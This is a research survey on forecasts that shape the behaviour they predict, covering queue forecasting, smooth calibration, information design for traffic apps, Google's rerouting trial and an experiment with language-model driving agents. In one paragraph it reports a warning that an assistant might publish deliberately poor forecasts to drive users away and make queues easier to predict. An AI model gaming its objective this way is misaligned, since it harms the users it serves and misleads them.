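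Because the two methods ran in different periods, the difference may have nothing to do with the algorithms. Menus, exams or the weather could have made the queues easier to predict in one period than in the other. Geiger and colleagues ran each method only once and give no margin of error. Expodamp also had an advantage because they had tuned α on earlier data, while the running average started with only a few days of queue data. Switching between the methods every week, or running both at once in different cafeterias, would have made the comparison more convincing.

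The trial was also a weak test of whether Expodamp prevents oscillation. If 45 of the 400 diners reacted to the forecast with a slope of −2 and the rest ignored it, the slope for the whole cafeteria would be only about −0.2. Even using yesterday's queues as the forecast would then have converged, since α(1 − β) would be 1.2. More people may have heard about the forecasts from app users, but probably not enough to cause flapping. If Expodamp was better, it was most likely because it kept up with gradual changes in the queues, as exponential smoothing does for forecasts that nobody reacts to.

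Geiger and colleagues measured only the forecast error, not waiting times or whether diners were better off. They could not tell whether the diners were in equilibrium, because that depends on preferences they did not observe. They also warn that an assistant might learn to publish poor forecasts for a while to drive its users away, if this made the queues easier to predict. Their theory implies, however, that an assistant could never predict better this way than by leading its users to an equilibrium.

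### Publishing a range

To remedy flapping, Mareček and colleagues publish a range of costs for each road, so that cautious and bold drivers react differently. In their first range scheme, a central system shifts each range at random but always keeps the latest true cost inside it. Suppose two roads both cost 1, so exact figures would show them as equal, and the published ranges are 0.5 to 1.5 for road A and 0.8 to 1.3 for road B. The boldest drivers compare the lower ends and take A, while the most cautious compare the upper ends and take B. If drivers' weights on the lower end are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the 60% with a weight above 0.4 take A.

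The width of the range matters. In their simulations, narrow ranges still caused severe flapping, and the average cost was lowest at intermediate widths.

People may object to an authority that deliberately adds randomness to its announcements. In their follow-up, Mareček and colleagues therefore had the authority announce the lowest and highest costs from recent periods, which are facts about the past. They tested this on a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, with 360,600 travellers and 76 road segments. Ranges based on the last 5, 10 or 20 periods led to lower total costs than publishing the latest or average travel times. However, this relied on capping each road's travel time at its value when the road is just full. Without the cap, the results were mixed, and a window of only two periods seemed to work best, which surprised the researchers.

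They also proved that traffic settles into a stable pattern if the range covers the entire past, the mix of drivers varies randomly from day to day and travel times don't rise too steeply with traffic. But a range that covers the entire past can never narrow, so a single terrible jam would affect the forecast forever. The theorem also doesn't show that the stable pattern is an equilibrium, so some drivers might do better by ignoring the ranges.

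This remedy works only if people interpret the ranges differently from one another. It could fail with AI agents built from the same model, because they may all interpret a message the same way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) investigates this possibility.

### Calibration when everyone can see the forecast

Expodamp works only if α suits the users' reactions. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) designed a forecaster that needs no information about how people will react, although its forecasts are meant to be right only on average.

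A forecaster can't guarantee ordinary calibration, where events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, if someone who controls the outcome sees the forecast first. Suppose that person makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Rain then always follows a forecast of 40% and never follows one of 60%, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Forecasters can avoid this by choosing their forecasts partly at random, but only if the other person has to act before seeing the forecast chosen. This doesn't help an assistant whose users are meant to read the forecast before they act.

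Foster and Hart's solution is to judge nearby forecasts together. Against the same rain-maker, the forecaster can announce 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then rains on every even day, so half of all days are rainy and every forecast was close to 50%. Ordinary calibration treats 50.01% and 49.99% as separate forecasts, each wrong by about 50 points. Smooth calibration gives a forecast at distance d from the one being judged a weight of, for example,

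1 − d/δ, or 0 if d is greater than δ

If δ is one percentage point, each of the two forecasts has a weight of 0.98 when we judge the other. The weighted frequency of rain around 49.99% is then 1/1.98, or 50.5%, so the error is only about half a point.

This may seem like cheating, since a person who knew the pattern could predict the weather perfectly, but whether it matters depends on how people use the forecast. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) describes smooth calibration as the property that matters for decision makers who respond smoothly, changing their behaviour only slightly when the forecast changes slightly. The forecasts for the two diners with the running average are smoothly calibrated, because they end up close to two-thirds and the diners come at noon two-thirds of the time. But the diners do not respond smoothly. Both come at one o'clock when the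 forecast is slightly above two-thirds and at noon when it is slightly below, so they always meet.

Alternating between two numbers works only against that particular rain-maker. Foster and Hart proved that a forecaster can guarantee smooth calibration against any opponent, with forecasts that involve no randomness and can therefore be public. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, gave a simpler proof based on balancing new errors against old ones. For each forecast x, the forecaster keeps a running total:

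G(x) = rainy days after forecast x − x × number of times x was used

Suppose it rained on 6 of the 10 days with a forecast of 40%, and on 4 of the 10 with a forecast of 50%. Then G is +2 for 40% and −1 for 50%. The forecaster announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so that the two totals cancel on average. Whether or not it rains, the new error is then expected to offset the old ones almost completely. A finer grid of forecasts makes the remainder negligible.

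This version uses randomness and achieves ordinary calibration. If the forecaster smooths the record so that the total changes continuously with the forecast, it can choose a single forecast that makes the total zero, without randomness. When the forecast consists of several numbers, finding such a forecast requires a fixed-point calculation. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because it repairs the past record without predicting tomorrow.

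Even so, it finds accurate forecasts when people react in a regular way. Suppose the outcome is always g(c) after a forecast of c, and g is continuous. Whenever the forecast is near c, the outcome is near g(c), so smooth calibration requires g(c) to be close to c for most forecasts. Most forecasts must therefore be close to fixed points of g. Expodamp can also find such points, but only if α is in the right range.

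Foster and Hart applied this to repeated games. Every player sees the same smoothly calibrated forecast of what each player will do, and chooses a nearly best response that varies continuously with the forecast. They proved that in the long run, play is close to a Nash equilibrium in almost all periods. The forecast c is close to the resulting play g(c), so by continuity g(c) is close to g(g(c)), and each player is nearly best-responding to what the others are actually doing. No player needs to know anyone else's payoffs.

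If each player instead relies on their own ordinary calibrated forecasts, the only guarantee is that the long-run average of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which players' choices may depend on linked signals. Foster and Hart stress that all players need the same forecast and suggest a "central bureau of statistics" could provide it. Their theorem, like Geiger and colleagues' Theorem 1, connects good public forecasts to equilibrium, but it also covers the period when the forecaster is still learning. It does not determine which equilibrium the players reach.

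A calibrated forecaster can also choose how much to reveal. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies a forecaster whose audience checks only whether the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose the chance of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A truthful forecaster would announce these numbers, but one who always announced 50% would also be calibrated, because half of all days are rainy. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70% would take it half the time with the truthful forecasts and never with the constant 50% forecast. The audience would catch a forecaster who exaggerated to 100% and 0%, since those forecasts would each be off by 20 points.

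### One forecast for many decisions

Diners use the same forecast for different decisions, and the assistant usually doesn't know what they want. Swap regret is one measure of how well a forecast serves a particular user. It is how much the user could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, for example by going at one o'clock every time they went at noon. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no decision maker who trusts them has any swap regret. The paper therefore measures miscalibration by the regret it causes.

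Calibration can take extremely long to achieve when a forecast contains many numbers. According to Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, the best guarantee then known for d numbers had a total error that grew with the number of days T as

T^(2d/(2d+1))

The cafeteria forecast had 18 numbers, so the average daily error over T days would shrink only as T^(−1/37). Halving it would take about 137 billion times as many days. This is a worst-case guarantee that holds even if an opponent chooses outcomes to make the forecasts wrong, and real queues are much more regular than that.

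Roth and Shi showed that users can do well without full calibration. For a diner who comes at noon whenever the forecast is below 55%, it is enough that the forecasts below 55% are right on average, and likewise those above. The 40% forecasts and the 50% forecasts don't have to be right separately. A forecaster that aims for this weaker property across all the ranges that might matter to someone can guarantee low swap regret for every user without knowing what any of them wants. For forecasts with more than two numbers, average regret falls roughly as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many days, however many numbers there are. This requires users to respond smoothly and the forecaster to know the maximum number of options they have. The computing time still grows exponentially with how many numbers each forecast contains.

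Later papers extend this approach. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) also avoids full calibration, and guarantees that trusting the forecast does about as well as any policy from a chosen set, even one that takes into account which action the forecast favours. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) examines whether a public forecaster can reduce users' regret as quickly as a learning algorithm tailored to each user.

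These guarantees do not apply directly to the cafeteria. In Roth and Shi's model, the outcome may depend on past forecasts but not on the one the forecaster has just drawn at random. In the cafeteria, diners read that forecast before they decide, and their decisions produce the outcome. Swap regret also treats the crowd as fixed, so it measures what a diner would have gained by coming at a different time, but not how much longer everyone else waited because that diner came at noon.

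## Traffic apps: one forecast for all, or different advice for each driver

Few drivers know every road between two places, so a navigation app can tell them about routes as well as delays. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) showed that learning about another road can make drivers' own trips longer.

### Learning about one more road

Their example has two groups of drivers and five roads. Roads 1 and 2 lead from the start to a halfway point, roads 3 and 4 lead from there to the destination, and road 5 runs from the start to the destination. Group A has 3,250 drivers, who know roads 2, 3 and 5. Group B has 1,000 drivers, who know roads 1, 4 and 5. An app then tells group A about road 1. The table shows the equilibrium before and after, with x as the number of drivers on a road in thousands and 12 minutes for each unit of travel time in the original example.

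| Road | Travel time in minutes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start to halfway) | 6x | 1,000 drivers, 6 min | 1,500 drivers, 9 min |
| 2 (start to halfway) | 12x + 9 | 750 drivers, 18 min | no drivers, 9 min |
| 3 (halfway to end) | 16x | 750 drivers, 12 min | 1,500 drivers, 24 min |
| 4 (halfway to end) | 24 | 1,000 drivers, 24 min | no drivers, 24 min |
| 5 (start to end) | 12x | 2,500 drivers, 30 min | 2,750 drivers, 33 min |

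Before the app, every trip takes 30 minutes. Road 1 then attracts group A because it takes 6 minutes, compared with 18 on road 2. Drivers switch to it from roads 2 and 5. This slows down road 1 for group B, whose drivers move to road 5. Traffic settles when every route takes 33 minutes, three minutes longer than before for both groups. Nobody in group A can recover that time by ignoring road 1, because road 2 followed by road 3 now takes 33 minutes too.

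This kind of outcome is a Nash equilibrium in a very large crowd, which traffic researchers call a Wardrop equilibrium. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that building a road can slow everyone down in such an equilibrium. Acemoglu and colleagues generalise this paradox to information, since learning about a road changes a driver's options just as building it does.

They also identified the networks in which the paradox cannot occur, whatever the delays and whichever roads each driver knows. These are exactly the networks that consist of one block, or several in a chain, where every route through a block includes a road that no other route through that block uses. A set of parallel roads meets this condition. The example would also meet it without road 5, because it would then be two pairs of parallel roads, one after the other. With road 5, the whole network is a single block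 and fails the condition, because other routes use both roads on the route along roads 1 and 3.

If only one group lacks information and the app tells it about every road, a weaker condition makes the network immune to the paradox, namely that no two routes use the same road in opposite directions. The five-road network meets this condition, so the paradox arises there only because some drivers still don't know about every road.

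Few real networks are immune in the stricter sense, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. But their theorem guarantees only that some combination of delays and knowledge produces the paradox, and such combinations could be rare. Immunity protects only the drivers who get new information. If two parallel roads connect two towns and half the drivers know only one of the roads, telling those drivers about the other can slow down the people who already used it.

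### A highway and a side road

Drivers may know every road but not which ones are blocked today. Suppose a highway always takes 60 minutes. A side road is equally likely to be clear or blocked, and if a share x of drivers take it, the trip lasts

60x minutes when it is clear

60x + 60 minutes when it is blocked

An app sees the condition of the side road and publishes a forecast. If the forecast leads everyone to put the chance of a blockage at q, they expect the side road to take 60x + 60q minutes. As long as this is less than 60, more drivers choose it. They stop when the two roads look equally good, which happens at

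x = 1 − q

If the app announces nothing, q is one half and half the drivers take the side road, which takes 30 minutes on clear days and 90 on blocked ones. If the app announces the exact condition, everyone takes the side road when it is clear, which then takes 60 minutes, and everyone takes the highway when the side road is blocked. A warning of a 30% chance of a blockage would send 70% of drivers to the side road, and they would again expect a 60-minute trip. Every public forecast therefore leaves every driver with an average trip of 60 minutes, because drivers crowd onto whichever road it favours and lose all the time the information could have saved them.

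Telling only some of them works better. If a share m of drivers learn the exact condition and the rest learn nothing, the average trip in equilibrium lasts

60 − 15m(1 − m) minutes

The average travel time across all drivers is lowest, at 56.25 minutes, when half of them have the app. Those drivers average 52.5 minutes, while the others still average 60. Beyond that, the benefit shrinks as more drivers get the app, and it disappears once everyone has it.

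People may also take time to adapt to new information. In the laboratory experiment in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving every participant data on past congestion was counterproductive in the short run. Once behaviour had adjusted, giving the data to some or all of them led to more efficient outcomes than giving it to nobody.

### Private recommendations

The app can do better still if it sends each driver a private recommendation. Suppose it recommends the side road to 70% of drivers when that road is clear and to 10% when it is blocked, and recommends the highway to the rest. It picks the drivers at random each day. All drivers know these percentages but not the day's conditions. If they all follow the recommendations, the side road takes 42 minutes when clear and 66 when blocked.

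Each driver can work out what a message implies. Over one clear day and one blocked day, 100 drivers receive 80 recommendations for the side road, 70 of them on the clear day. A driver sent to the side road therefore faces a clear road with probability 7/8 and expects it to take

7/8 × 42 + 1/8 × 66 = 45 minutes

This beats the highway's 60. The same 100 drivers receive 120 recommendations for the highway, 30 of them on the clear day. A driver sent to the highway therefore gives the side road only a one-in-four chance of being clear, and would expect it to take

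1/4 × 42 + 3/4 × 66 = 60 minutes

That is no better than the highway, so this driver has no reason to disobey either. On average, 40% of drivers expect a 45-minute trip and 60% expect a 60-minute trip, so the average is 54 minutes.

Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, write the obedience constraint in a form that covers any number of roads and conditions. Let p(s) be the probability of condition s, x_r(s) the share of drivers whom the app sends to road r in that condition, and T_r(s) the resulting travel time. For every road r that the app recommends and every alternative a, the constraint is

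Σ p(s) × x_r(s) × ( T_a(s) − T_r(s) ) ≥ 0, summed over all conditions s

For drivers sent to the highway, the sum is 0.5 × 0.3 × (42 − 60) + 0.5 × 0.9 × (66 − 60), which is 0. For drivers sent to the side road, it is 0.5 × 0.7 × (60 − 42) + 0.5 × 0.1 × (60 − 66), which is 6.

An authority that could order drivers to take a particular route would send half of them to the side road when it is clear and none when it is blocked, which gives an average of 52.5 minutes. This plan would fail as a recommendation, because a driver sent to the highway would expect the side road to take only 50 minutes and would take that road instead.

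| Arrangement | On side road when clear | On side road when blocked | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 50% | 60 min |
| Exact public forecast | 100% | 0% | 60 min |
| Half the drivers informed | 75% | 25% | 56.25 min |
| Private recommendations | 70% | 10% | 54 min |
| Best recommendations that drivers obey | about 65% | about 15% | 53.8 min |
| Direct control | 50% | 0% | 52.5 min |

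The private recommendations work because they keep some drivers on the highway on clear days, when an exact public forecast would send every driver to the side road. These drivers stay because advice to stay usually means that the side road is blocked.

The lottery is as necessary as the percentages. If the app always sent the same 30% of drivers to the highway, they would learn nothing from its message about the day's conditions. They would expect the side road to take 54 minutes, the average of 42 and 66, and would switch to it. The messages must also stay private, because drivers who compared enough of them could work out whether the road was clear, and everyone's trip would again take 60 minutes.

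### Correlated equilibrium and information design

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the underlying idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. An adviser draws a combination of actions at random from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action, and no player can expect to gain by disobeying if the others obey. Any Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which players learn nothing new about the others' actions from their own instructions.

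Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2026), in *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*, give an example with no roads and no uncertain conditions. People can stay out of an online platform and get 1, or join it. If a share y join, each of them gets 4y or 4 − 4y, whichever is smaller, so joining is worth 2 when the platform is half full and nothing when it is empty or full. Without advice, there are three equilibria, in which nobody, a quarter or three quarters of the people join, and the average payoff in each is 1. Now suppose an adviser tells everyone to stay out one time in three, and otherwise tells a random half to join. Those told to join get 2. Someone told to stay out can't tell whether the platform will be empty or half full, and these are equally likely, so joining is worth 1 on average, the same as staying out. Nobody gains by ignoring the advice, and when everyone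 follows it the average payoff rises to 4/3.

On roads, this works only if drivers are somewhat uncertain about conditions. If they knew that the side road was clear, anyone sent to the highway would switch as long as the side road took less than an hour. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) proved a general version for a broad class of large games, which includes traffic on roads that slow down as they fill. If everyone knows the conditions in such a game, a correlated equilibrium can only pick at random among ordinary equilibria.

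The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris extended Aumann's definition in 2016 to advisers who know something the players don't. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, the recommendations can depend on what the adviser knows as well as on chance, and each player does best by following their recommendation, given what it reveals. The private recommendations for the highway and the side road meet this definition.

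Information design is the problem of choosing what to tell each person so that their behaviour best serves the designer's objective. Das, Kamenica and Mirka (2025) applied it to uncertain road conditions in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, first given as a conference talk in 2017, and showed that well-chosen information can reduce congestion. A designer could send maps, travel times or coloured warnings, but needs to consider only recommendations. If a red warning leads a driver to take the highway, the designer can send "take the highway" instead, and the driver will have the same reason to do so. Economists call this the revelation principle.

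### What obedience protects drivers from

Obedience rules out advice that drivers would expect to slow them down. In the highway example, it also keeps the average trip to 60 minutes or less, because the highway is always available and always takes 60 minutes.

One in eight drivers sent to the side road still finds it blocked and spends 66 minutes there. The recommendations also leave out information that would help a driver. Someone who learned the exact road condition while everyone else followed the recommendations would average 51 minutes instead of 54, so a driver has reason to pay for a better source, or to open several accounts and compare the messages.

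Drivers may also obey an app that isn't designed to help them. Suppose a chain of petrol stations on the side road owns the app. It could send 80% of drivers down that road when it is clear and 40% when it is blocked. A driver sent there would put the chance of a clear road at two thirds and expect the trip to take 2/3 × 48 + 1/3 × 84, or exactly 60 minutes. A driver sent to the highway would expect the side road to take 75 minutes. Everyone would obey, and the side road's average share of traffic would rise from 50% to 60%. Drivers would gain nothing from the app's knowledge, and people who live along the side road would get more noise.

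Drivers can only judge a recommendation if they know how the app chooses it, so the designer has to commit to a rule in advance. Once drivers trust the 70% and 10% rule, even a well-meaning designer would be tempted every day to break it, because doing so would lower that day's average travel time. On a clear day, sending only half the drivers to the side road would cut the average from 47.4 minutes to 45. On a blocked day, sending nobody there would cut it from 60.6 to 60. But this is the direct-control policy, which drivers have reason to disobey once they know about it.

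The app's record could make its promise credible. Under the rule, a driver sent to the side road should find it blocked about one time in eight. If that never happened, the app would be breaking its promise. A single driver would need many trips to be sure, but an auditor with the app's records could check quickly. If the app kept its rule secret, nobody could check whether it was followed, and drivers would have no basis for forming the beliefs that the obedience constraints depend on.

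### When private advice can reach the best outcome

In the example, recommendations get close to the 52.5 minutes of direct control but can't match it. They could if blockages were worse. If a blockage added 75 minutes instead of 60, the app could send half the drivers to the side road on clear days and none on blocked days, and they would all obey. A driver sent to the highway would expect the side road to take 1/3 × 30 + 2/3 × 75, or 60 minutes. The longer delay deters drivers from disobeying but slows no one who obeys, because the app sends nobody to the side road when it is blocked.

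Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, found the exact conditions under which this is possible on networks where delays rise linearly with traffic and the traffic on each road reveals how many drivers take each route. They require the recommendations to be fair, meaning that drivers with the same start and destination have the same chance of receiving each message. Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, in *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, also focus on private messages because, they say, public ones, including full disclosure, are known to fall short of the best outcome.

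A set of recommendations might have equilibria other than the one in which everyone obeys. On the platform, for example, if everybody ignored the advice and stayed out, a person who joined alone would get 0 instead of 1. Koessler and colleagues (2026) proved that this problem largely disappears with congestion. If each driver picks a single road and every road slows down as it fills, any way of distributing information leads to only one pattern of traffic. On networks where routes share roads, several patterns may be possible, but all have the same average travel time. The highway example shows why. Drivers sent to the highway are indifferent between the two roads, but if some took the side road, it would slow down and they would do better on the highway.

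Koessler and colleagues also show how to deliver the messages using a finite number of groups. For example, to send 70% of drivers to the side road when it is clear and 10% when it is blocked, an app can divide drivers into ten equal groups and pick seven at random on clear days and one on blocked days.

Drivers may not share the designer's view of the odds. Those sent to the highway expect the same travel time on either road if they think the side road is clear half the time, so anyone who thinks it is clear more often would disobey. Hu and Ferguson study recommendations that people obey under a range of beliefs. If the app sent 17% of drivers to the side road on blocked days instead of 10%, the extra traffic would make disobedience riskier. Even drivers who thought the side road was clear 60% of the time would then obey, and the average trip would last 54.6 minutes instead of 54.

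Hu and Ferguson proved that the lowest average travel time the app can achieve never falls as the range of beliefs widens. They also proved that drivers will follow the app's advice, whatever they believed beforehand, if it recommends the equilibrium for the day's actual condition. In the example, the app would send everyone to the side road when it is clear and nobody when it is blocked, which brings the average back to 60 minutes. The gain from private advice therefore depends on knowing roughly what drivers believe.

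The operator of a delivery or taxi fleet chooses routes for its vehicles, so it can send a few on slower routes if this speeds up the rest. Suppose a fleet makes up half the traffic and the side road is always clear. The independent drivers all take the side road. The fleet minimizes its average travel time by sending half of its vehicles on the side road and half on the highway. The side road then takes 45 minutes instead of 60. The fleet averages 52.5 minutes, and the independent drivers average 45 because none of them take the highway.

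Independent drivers can also undo a fleet's efforts. In *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information*, Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026) model a fleet and a crowd of selfish drivers who each receive different information about the roads, and give conditions for a unique equilibrium. In their example with two parallel roads, the selfish drivers fill whichever road the fleet leaves emptier. The two roads end up equally slow in every road condition, as they would if all the drivers were selfish and fully informed.

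### Evidence from real roads

The best field evidence comes from a six-month experiment that Google ran in ten large US cities (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). Google chose about 100 frequently congested road segments in each city and penalized them in the Google Maps routing algorithm, so the app recommended alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road. This changed fewer than 2% of trips.

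Google alternated between the modified and the normal algorithm on consecutive days across each whole city, a method called a switchback design. This was better than assigning drivers at random, because rerouting one car also changes the trips of cars around it. With random assignment, drivers in the comparison group would also have benefited from the faster traffic, and the effect would have looked smaller than it was.

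Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all the segments that the change affected, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at peak times. Any slowdowns elsewhere therefore did not cancel out the gains on the busy roads. The overall gain was small, since a 0.35% increase in speed saves about six seconds on a half-hour trip.

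Results varied between cities. Speeds on the targeted roads in Los Angeles rose by about 4.6%, according to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026). Engadget's *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic* reports a 3.3% increase on the Downtown Connector, a busy highway through Atlanta, as the app moved drivers to the city's beltway.

Unwire.hk reports that the alternative routes took only about 30 seconds longer on average than the fastest ones. Small diversions can be worthwhile because the drivers who switch lose little. If everyone is on the clear side road and an app moves 1% of them to the highway, the other 99% each save 36 seconds. The diverted drivers still take an hour, although each could save about 36 seconds by going back. The diverted drivers in Google's experiment also had a slight reason to ignore the advice. The recommendations worked because people trusted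 the app, didn't check, or didn't care about half a minute.

This makes it more important who sets the objective and whether users know it. iPhoned's *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien* reports that Google would not tell the news site SFGate whether local authorities had known about the test, and that it remained unclear whether drivers had been informed. Drivers could still ignore the recommended route or use another app. Most would probably accept a 30-second detour to speed up traffic overall, but they can't refuse a detour they don't know about.

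The experiment compared two versions of Google Maps, so it can't show how traffic would flow without navigation apps. It also can't show the effects of a permanent change, because the algorithm switched back and forth. Faster roads attract more drivers over time, and study co-author Alexandre Bayen told reporters that the team had kept the changes marginal partly for this reason, unwire.hk reports.

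*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) describes Google's own simulation of Salt Lake City traffic with and without the app. The simulation started from the routes that people actually took, then rerouted a share of vehicles equal to the share of Google Maps users. In the simulation, rerouting reduced those vehicles' travel time by 6.5%, but this figure does not estimate the effect on other vehicles.

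In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of drivers who follow an app from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran each step ten times with different drivers. The app users' routes came from six real services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to reflect imperfect knowledge.

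In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell at first as more drivers used an app, but beyond a certain point the benefit often shrank or disappeared. In Rome, Bing Maps cut emissions most when 20% of drivers used it. At high adoption, it raised emissions by up to 9.1% compared with no app, and Google Maps raised them by up to 2.2%. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19% to 22% when everyone used them. A TomTom service that plans each route to save fuel followed much the same pattern as the others, so greener individual routes did not ensure lower total emissions.

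The likely reason is that the apps send drivers to the same roads. When everyone used an app, the number of road segments that carried any traffic fell by 12% to 14% in Florence, 4% to 7% in Milan and 10% to 14% in Rome. As in the highway example, information was most useful when only some drivers had it.

### Side streets

Residents often complain that apps send through traffic down streets that weren't meant for it. Before smartphones, most drivers kept to freeways and main roads because they didn't know the back routes, according to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018), which reports on research suggesting that apps can worsen traffic in some areas. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* collected complaints from French towns. One official had seen apps suggest secondary roads when the main road was hardly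 congested, and said the mayor's office had tried to contact some of the companies without success. Another criticised Waze for using its own road classification, which doesn't distinguish streets that lead to schools or hospitals from other urban streets.

These accounts show that the problem exists in particular places, but they don't measure how common it is. In simulations by Cornacchia and colleagues, by contrast, traffic moved towards major roads as more drivers used an app. Those roads' share of emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence and from 10% to 26% in Milan. However, the simulated apps planned routes from typical traffic conditions instead of live ones, so they could not react to an accident by sending a queue of cars through a village, which is when residents are most likely to notice the diverted traffic. Google's experiment doesn't show how common the problem is either,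 because it deliberately moved drivers to similar types of road.

An app could take residents into account without making drivers worse off. In the highway example, it could send 60% of drivers to the side road when it is clear and 20% when it is blocked, instead of 70% and 10%. Drivers would still follow the advice, and their trips would still average 54 minutes. The side road would carry the same traffic on average, but less on its busiest days. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (Wu and Amin, 2019) studies this kind of problem, in which a designer wants to limit traffic spilling onto one route, such as urban streets, and can inform only some of the drivers.

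App companies have no obligation to pursue this aim, and cities often lack the data to judge the apps' effects. A California bill, AB 2015, would require the state's transportation agency to work with local governments to study how navigation apps affect highways and local roads, including safety and emergency response, and to report by January 1, 2028. According to unwire.hk, the legislature had passed the bill by September 2026, but the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it. Ricardo Olea, a traffic engineer in San Francisco, argued that apps can't solve the city's traffic problems by rerouting cars, and that the real remedy is fewer cars on the road.

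## AI agents warned about a crowded road

Drivers who use a traffic app still choose their own route, but they could leave that choice to an AI agent. If many of these agents run on the same language model, they may all react the same way to a traffic message. Takahiro Ezaki, Naoto Imura and Katsuhiro Nishinari of the University of Tokyo tested this in August and September 2026. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, they report that adding one sentence to a daily broadcast lengthened the agents' average trip from 64 to 95 minutes.

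### Two identical roads

Fifty agents commute every morning on one of two identical roads. If a share p of them take a road, the trip on it lasts

20 + 80p minutes

The average trip is each road's travel time, weighted by its share of the drivers:

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 20 + 80(p² + (1 − p)²)

Since p² + (1 − p)² equals ½ + 2(p − ½)², this simplifies to

average time = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

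The average travel time is 60 minutes when the drivers split evenly and 100 when they all take the same road. Compared with an even split, a 60:40 split adds only 1.6 minutes, while a 90:10 split adds 25.6.

*A Framework for Exploring Social Interactions in Multiagent Decision-Making for Two-Queue Systems* (2026) proves that when people choose between two identical queues, a split is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the numbers differ by at most one. For 50 drivers, that means 25 on each road. This split also gives the lowest possible average time, even though each driver chooses selfishly. Another equilibrium is for every driver to toss a coin each morning, which gives an average of 60.8 minutes.

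### Four broadcasts

Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with extended reasoning switched off. The agents started on random roads. From the second day on, each agent's prompt contained the rules, its own road and travel time on the last five days, the day's broadcast, and a request to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The agents could not communicate with one another. Ezaki and colleagues tested each broadcast in ten 60-day runs and excluded the first five days of each run from the results.

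| Broadcast | Took the previously emptier road | Changed roads each day | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times | 69% | 66% | 71 min |
| Tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 71% | 64 min |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many may follow it | 4% | 7% | 95 min |

Without a broadcast, the agents kept switching back and forth between the roads. In one run, 29 of the 50 agents were on the slower road on the second day. The next morning, all 29 switched while 19 of the other 21 stayed put, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. After that, almost everyone changed roads every day.

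A much simpler learning rule did better. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated drivers who keep a running estimate of each road's travel time and usually pick the road that looks faster. Without a broadcast, these drivers averaged 61 minutes. Publishing yesterday's times made them switch back and forth between roads and raised their average to 91 minutes, although the same information helped the GPT agents.

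### How the warning defeats its own prediction

Suppose road B is emptier. The broadcast names B and adds that many drivers are expected to see this and switch, so B may become congested. An agent that believes the warning does best to stay on road A. Nearly all the agents draw this conclusion from the same message, so hardly anyone moves to B and the warning turns out to be false. B is still emptier the next morning, so the agents receive the same message, and the pattern repeats every day.

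Unlike the cafeteria assistant's forecasts, this warning stays the same even when its prediction turns out wrong. The agents are always told to expect a rush to the emptier road, so the crowd stays on the other road.

A typical split was 47 to 3. An agent on the crowded road then faces this choice:

staying: 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes

switching alone: 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes

Switching would save almost 69 minutes, so the split is far from a Nash equilibrium. Yet when Ezaki and colleagues continued the runs to day 100, the split persisted in all ten.

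The agents had enough information to find the better road. A trip of 95 minutes implies that about 47 of the 50 drivers are on the same road and the other is nearly empty. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning made this explicit, but the average trip fell only to 86 minutes. Direct experience did not help either: in groups of 20, agents almost never switched after a slow day, and the few that reached the fast road went back to the slow one the next morning.

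In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or causing congestion. This fits the explanation above, but an agent's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its choice.

On day 31, the agents received the previous day's travel times instead of the warning. This broke the pattern immediately, but at least 96% of them then took the empty road and jammed it, so trips that day still averaged 94 to 100 minutes. Over days 36 to 50, trips averaged 67 to 74 minutes.

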